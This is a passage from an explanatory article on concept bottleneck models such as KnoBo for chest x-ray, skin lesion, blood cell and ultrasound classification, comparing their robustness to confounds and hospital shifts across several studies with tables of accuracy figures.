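An explicit layer of words is clearly not enough to make a model robust to confounded training data. LaBo also has one, and its out-of-domain accuracy on x-rays was only 4.1 points above the linear probe's. Its advantage with few training images doesn't carry over to confounded ones, perhaps because it uses those images to select its phrases. The bottleneck with a side channel uses KnoBo's list of concepts but did no better than the linear probe, evidently because the confound could influence the predicted label through the side channel.

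Training on the concept data raised out-of-domain accuracy on x-rays from 30.7% to 55.1%, even without a bottleneck. Yang and colleagues adapted language-shaped learning, which fine-tunes the encoder on the same images and yes-or-no answers that KnoBo's concept classifiers learn from. A linear probe then predicts the label from the encoder's unreadable features. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy (%) for each x-ray confound.

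| Confound | Linear probe | Black box with concept data | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 46.7 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Age | 11.4 | 53.8 | 38.8 |
| Position (standing or lying down) | 17.0 | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| Race | 71.4 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| Collection the x-ray came from | 6.8 | 31.8 | 52.3 |

The black box with concept data beat KnoBo by 15 points on age. Without the last row, the black box averages 60.9% and KnoBo 60.4%, so KnoBo's overall lead comes entirely from the test in which each condition's x-rays came from a different collection. Similarly, KnoBo's largest lead by far on the skin datasets was on the hospital confound (77.5% against 27.9%). Differences in equipment and processing can affect a whole image, and a feature vector may preserve them better than 150 concept scores. KnoBo was also more accurate than this black box in-domain on x-rays, and it led by 6.1 points on ordinary x-rays.

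Some of the benefit may come from what amounts to extra labeled data. The question "Is there lung collapse?" came from a PubMed search for atelectasis, and the source sentence defines atelectasis by lung collapse. So even though the question excludes the word "atelectasis", its concept classifier can still be an atelectasis detector, trained on x-rays without the planted confound. Both KnoBo and the black box with concept data benefit from this.

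Yang and colleagues also removed parts of KnoBo one at a time. An earlier version of *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Version | X-rays: in-domain | X-rays: out-of-domain | Skin: out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| CLIP scores instead of trained concept classifiers | 87.8 | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| No penalty on the weights | 91.6 | 48.1 | 69.1 |

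On x-rays, the penalty raises out-of-domain accuracy by 10.7 points and lowers in-domain accuracy by 1.9. Without it, KnoBo is less accurate out-of-domain than the black box with the same concept data. On skin lesions, both parts have small effects, no larger than the discrepancy in the published average.

The penalty gives the strongest reason to think that writing concepts in words matters, because it uses knowledge that the words make it possible to add. A language model or a doctor can say whether lung collapse should count toward atelectasis, but nobody can say which sign entry 403 of a feature vector should have. Without the penalty, a list of words helps much less.

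The source of the knowledge made little difference to accuracy. When GPT-4 wrote the concepts from memory, the average of in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy was 72.9% on x-rays and 78.4% on skin lesions. The averages were 74.3% and 78.3% with PubMed, and 72.0% and 77.5% with medical textbooks. Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret. When GPT-4, a stronger language model, replaced the one that read the reports, out-of-domain accuracy fell by 2.0 points on x-rays and rose by 1.1 points on skin lesions.

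These experiments don't show whether the penalty works because its signs are medically correct. Random signs would also restrict the weights, so comparing the two would show how much the medical knowledge contributes.

### Sources and ratings for the concepts

Searching PubMed also provides a source for every concept. A doctor who doubts that a waxy appearance matters can look up the passage, which comes from a medical exam guide's description of seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The source supports only the choice of question, because a language model assigns the sign in the penalty separately.

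Two medical students rated 30 randomly chosen concepts from each list from 1 to 4 on *relevance* (usefulness for diagnosis) and *groundability* (whether someone could check the concept from the image).

| Source of concepts | Relevance: x-rays | Relevance: skin | Groundability: x-rays | Groundability: skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 from memory | 3.83 | 3.93 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| PubMed | 3.70 | 3.83 | 2.77 | 3.20 |

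The students found the PubMed concepts slightly less relevant than those GPT-4 wrote from memory, but with only 30 concepts and two raters, the difference could be due to chance. Groundability was lower than relevance throughout. One failed concept was "Can worsening consolidation be observed?", which a single x-ray can't answer because it shows only one moment. Other concepts repeated each other, such as questions about a lesion's irregular shape and its irregular borders.

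### Images from other hospitals and laboratories

Yang and colleagues' confounds are artificial in ways that favor a model like KnoBo. Each confound matches the label perfectly in training and is completely reversed in testing, and the age test uses only patients aged 30 or under and 60 or over. Each test also has only two labels, so a single sign per concept, showing which label it favors, can help a lot. KnoBo also needs a large collection of images with reports, which rules out many rare conditions. Training each concept on 100 reports instead of 2,000 lowered its overall x-ray score only from 73.7% to 72.1%, but the encoder had still learned from the full collection.

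Later studies have mostly tested related models on natural differences between datasets. *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) trained bottlenecks to identify white blood cells and tested them on images made with different stains and equipment. A pathologist ranked 11 concepts by importance for each cell type. A penalty then encouraged predictions to change when the model lost an important concept and to stay the same when it lost an unimportant one.

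Pang and colleagues included a control with random rankings. Their main measure is the F1 score averaged over cell types, in percent:

| Test images | No ranking | Random ranking | Pathologist's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scirep | 66.3 | 67.4 | 70.5 |
| RaabinWBC | 54.5 | 52.7 | 58.4 |

This suggests that the content of the knowledge matters, although the confidence intervals overlap. All the scores are far below the 99% that these models reached in-domain, so the concepts did little to protect against a change of stain.

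He, Tang and colleagues (2025) reran the method in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* and got less encouraging results. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in percent for two image networks.

| Test images | Network | Without clinical ranking | With clinical ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | VGG16 | 65.7 | 62.1 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-34 | 62.9 | 62.3 |
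| Blood cells, Scirep | VGG16 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| Blood cells, Scirep | ResNet-34 | 80.3 | 83.0 |
| Blood cells, RaabinWBC | VGG16 | 75.1 | 77.2 |
| Blood cells, RaabinWBC | ResNet-34 | 37.4 | 16.7 |

Accuracy fell in four of the six comparisons. For skin lesions with VGG16 and a linear label predictor, Pang and colleagues had reported that F1 rose from 58.9 to 60.1, but He and colleagues found that it fell from 58.7 to 56.0. Accuracy falls partly because the concept scores themselves become unreliable on the test data. For example, cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, is mostly blue in the training images but pink in RaabinWBC.

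Named concepts do offer a way to repair such a model. He et al. compare each concept's scores on a few labeled new images with its usual scores, then switch off concepts that misfire and double those that respond too weakly. With four images per cell type, this raised ResNet-34's accuracy on RaabinWBC from 37.4% to 55.0%. Fine-tuning on the same images raised it to 75.7% but reduced accuracy on the original kind of image from 99.8% to 63.0%.

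*Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) compares a concept model with a black box more directly, using a clinical dataset from the Mayo Clinic. It adds a bottleneck with 34 concepts to a model that reads ultrasound images of the ovaries. On 164 in-domain images, the black box was right 89.0% of the time and the concept model 85.0%. On 644 out-of-domain images, the black box was right 73.0% of the time and the concept model 74.0%. Thapa and colleagues then found concept changes that would correct the concept model's mistakes on held-out images. Using these changes to retrain its label predictor raised out-of-domain accuracy to 75.3%.

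With 644 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the two models perform about equally out-of-domain. The concept model's accuracy fell less from the in-domain test to the out-of-domain test mostly because it started lower. Medical experts reviewed its predictions and concept changes, but the study did not test whether using the model improves diagnosis.

Written concepts can help in a new hospital only if their meanings also hold there. *Glyph* (2026) examined this for concepts that a program had learned from radiology reports. It could put 88.6% of the concepts into words at the original hospital, and those interpretations held for 76.6% at one outside hospital and 86.7% at another.

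### When a written concept is the shortcut

The list of concepts can include the confound, or the networks that score the concepts can learn it. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trained models on colored digits whose color was linked to whether the digit was odd or even, then reversed the link in the test data. Every concept model tested relied on the color. After the researchers corrected the digit concept by hand, one model reached about 90% accuracy, because its rule kept color separate from the odd-or-even label. The networks that detect the concepts had been trained on the confounded images. KnoBo trains its concept classifiers on other images, which may be one of its main advantages.

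In an experiment in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), most training photographs of beds included cats, while the test photographs showed beds with dogs. When the researchers deleted the "cat" concept from a linear concept model, its accuracy on beds fell to zero. The concept list made the model's reliance on cats easy to find, but the model had not learned any other way to recognize a bed.

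Limiting the rule before or during training may work better. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, had a radiologist mark which of 11 findings each condition can cause. Unlike KnoBo's penalty, this allows for "no link". Their model computes the probability of a finding as

1 − (1 − *λ*) × Π (1 − *η*)

where the product runs over the conditions present, *η* is the chance that a condition produces the finding, and *λ* is the chance that it appears for some other reason. The model then works backward from the findings to the conditions. It had an AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.763 when it could learn any link and 0.683 for an ordinary network. But all the x-rays came from one collection, so the result doesn't show that the radiologist's links help elsewhere.

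Wu and colleagues looked for shortcuts among written findings on a much larger scale, using 376,194 phrases from radiology reports to interpret classifiers that predict 221 diagnoses from CT scans. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and heart arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Such calcium is common in older people, so it may be a proxy for age. For 86 of the diagnoses, Wu and colleagues then restricted the classifiers to evidence that clinicians had specified. The average AUC was 0.751 with the restriction and 0.741 without it, so removing the unrelated phrases did not reduce accuracy even on patients from the same dataset.
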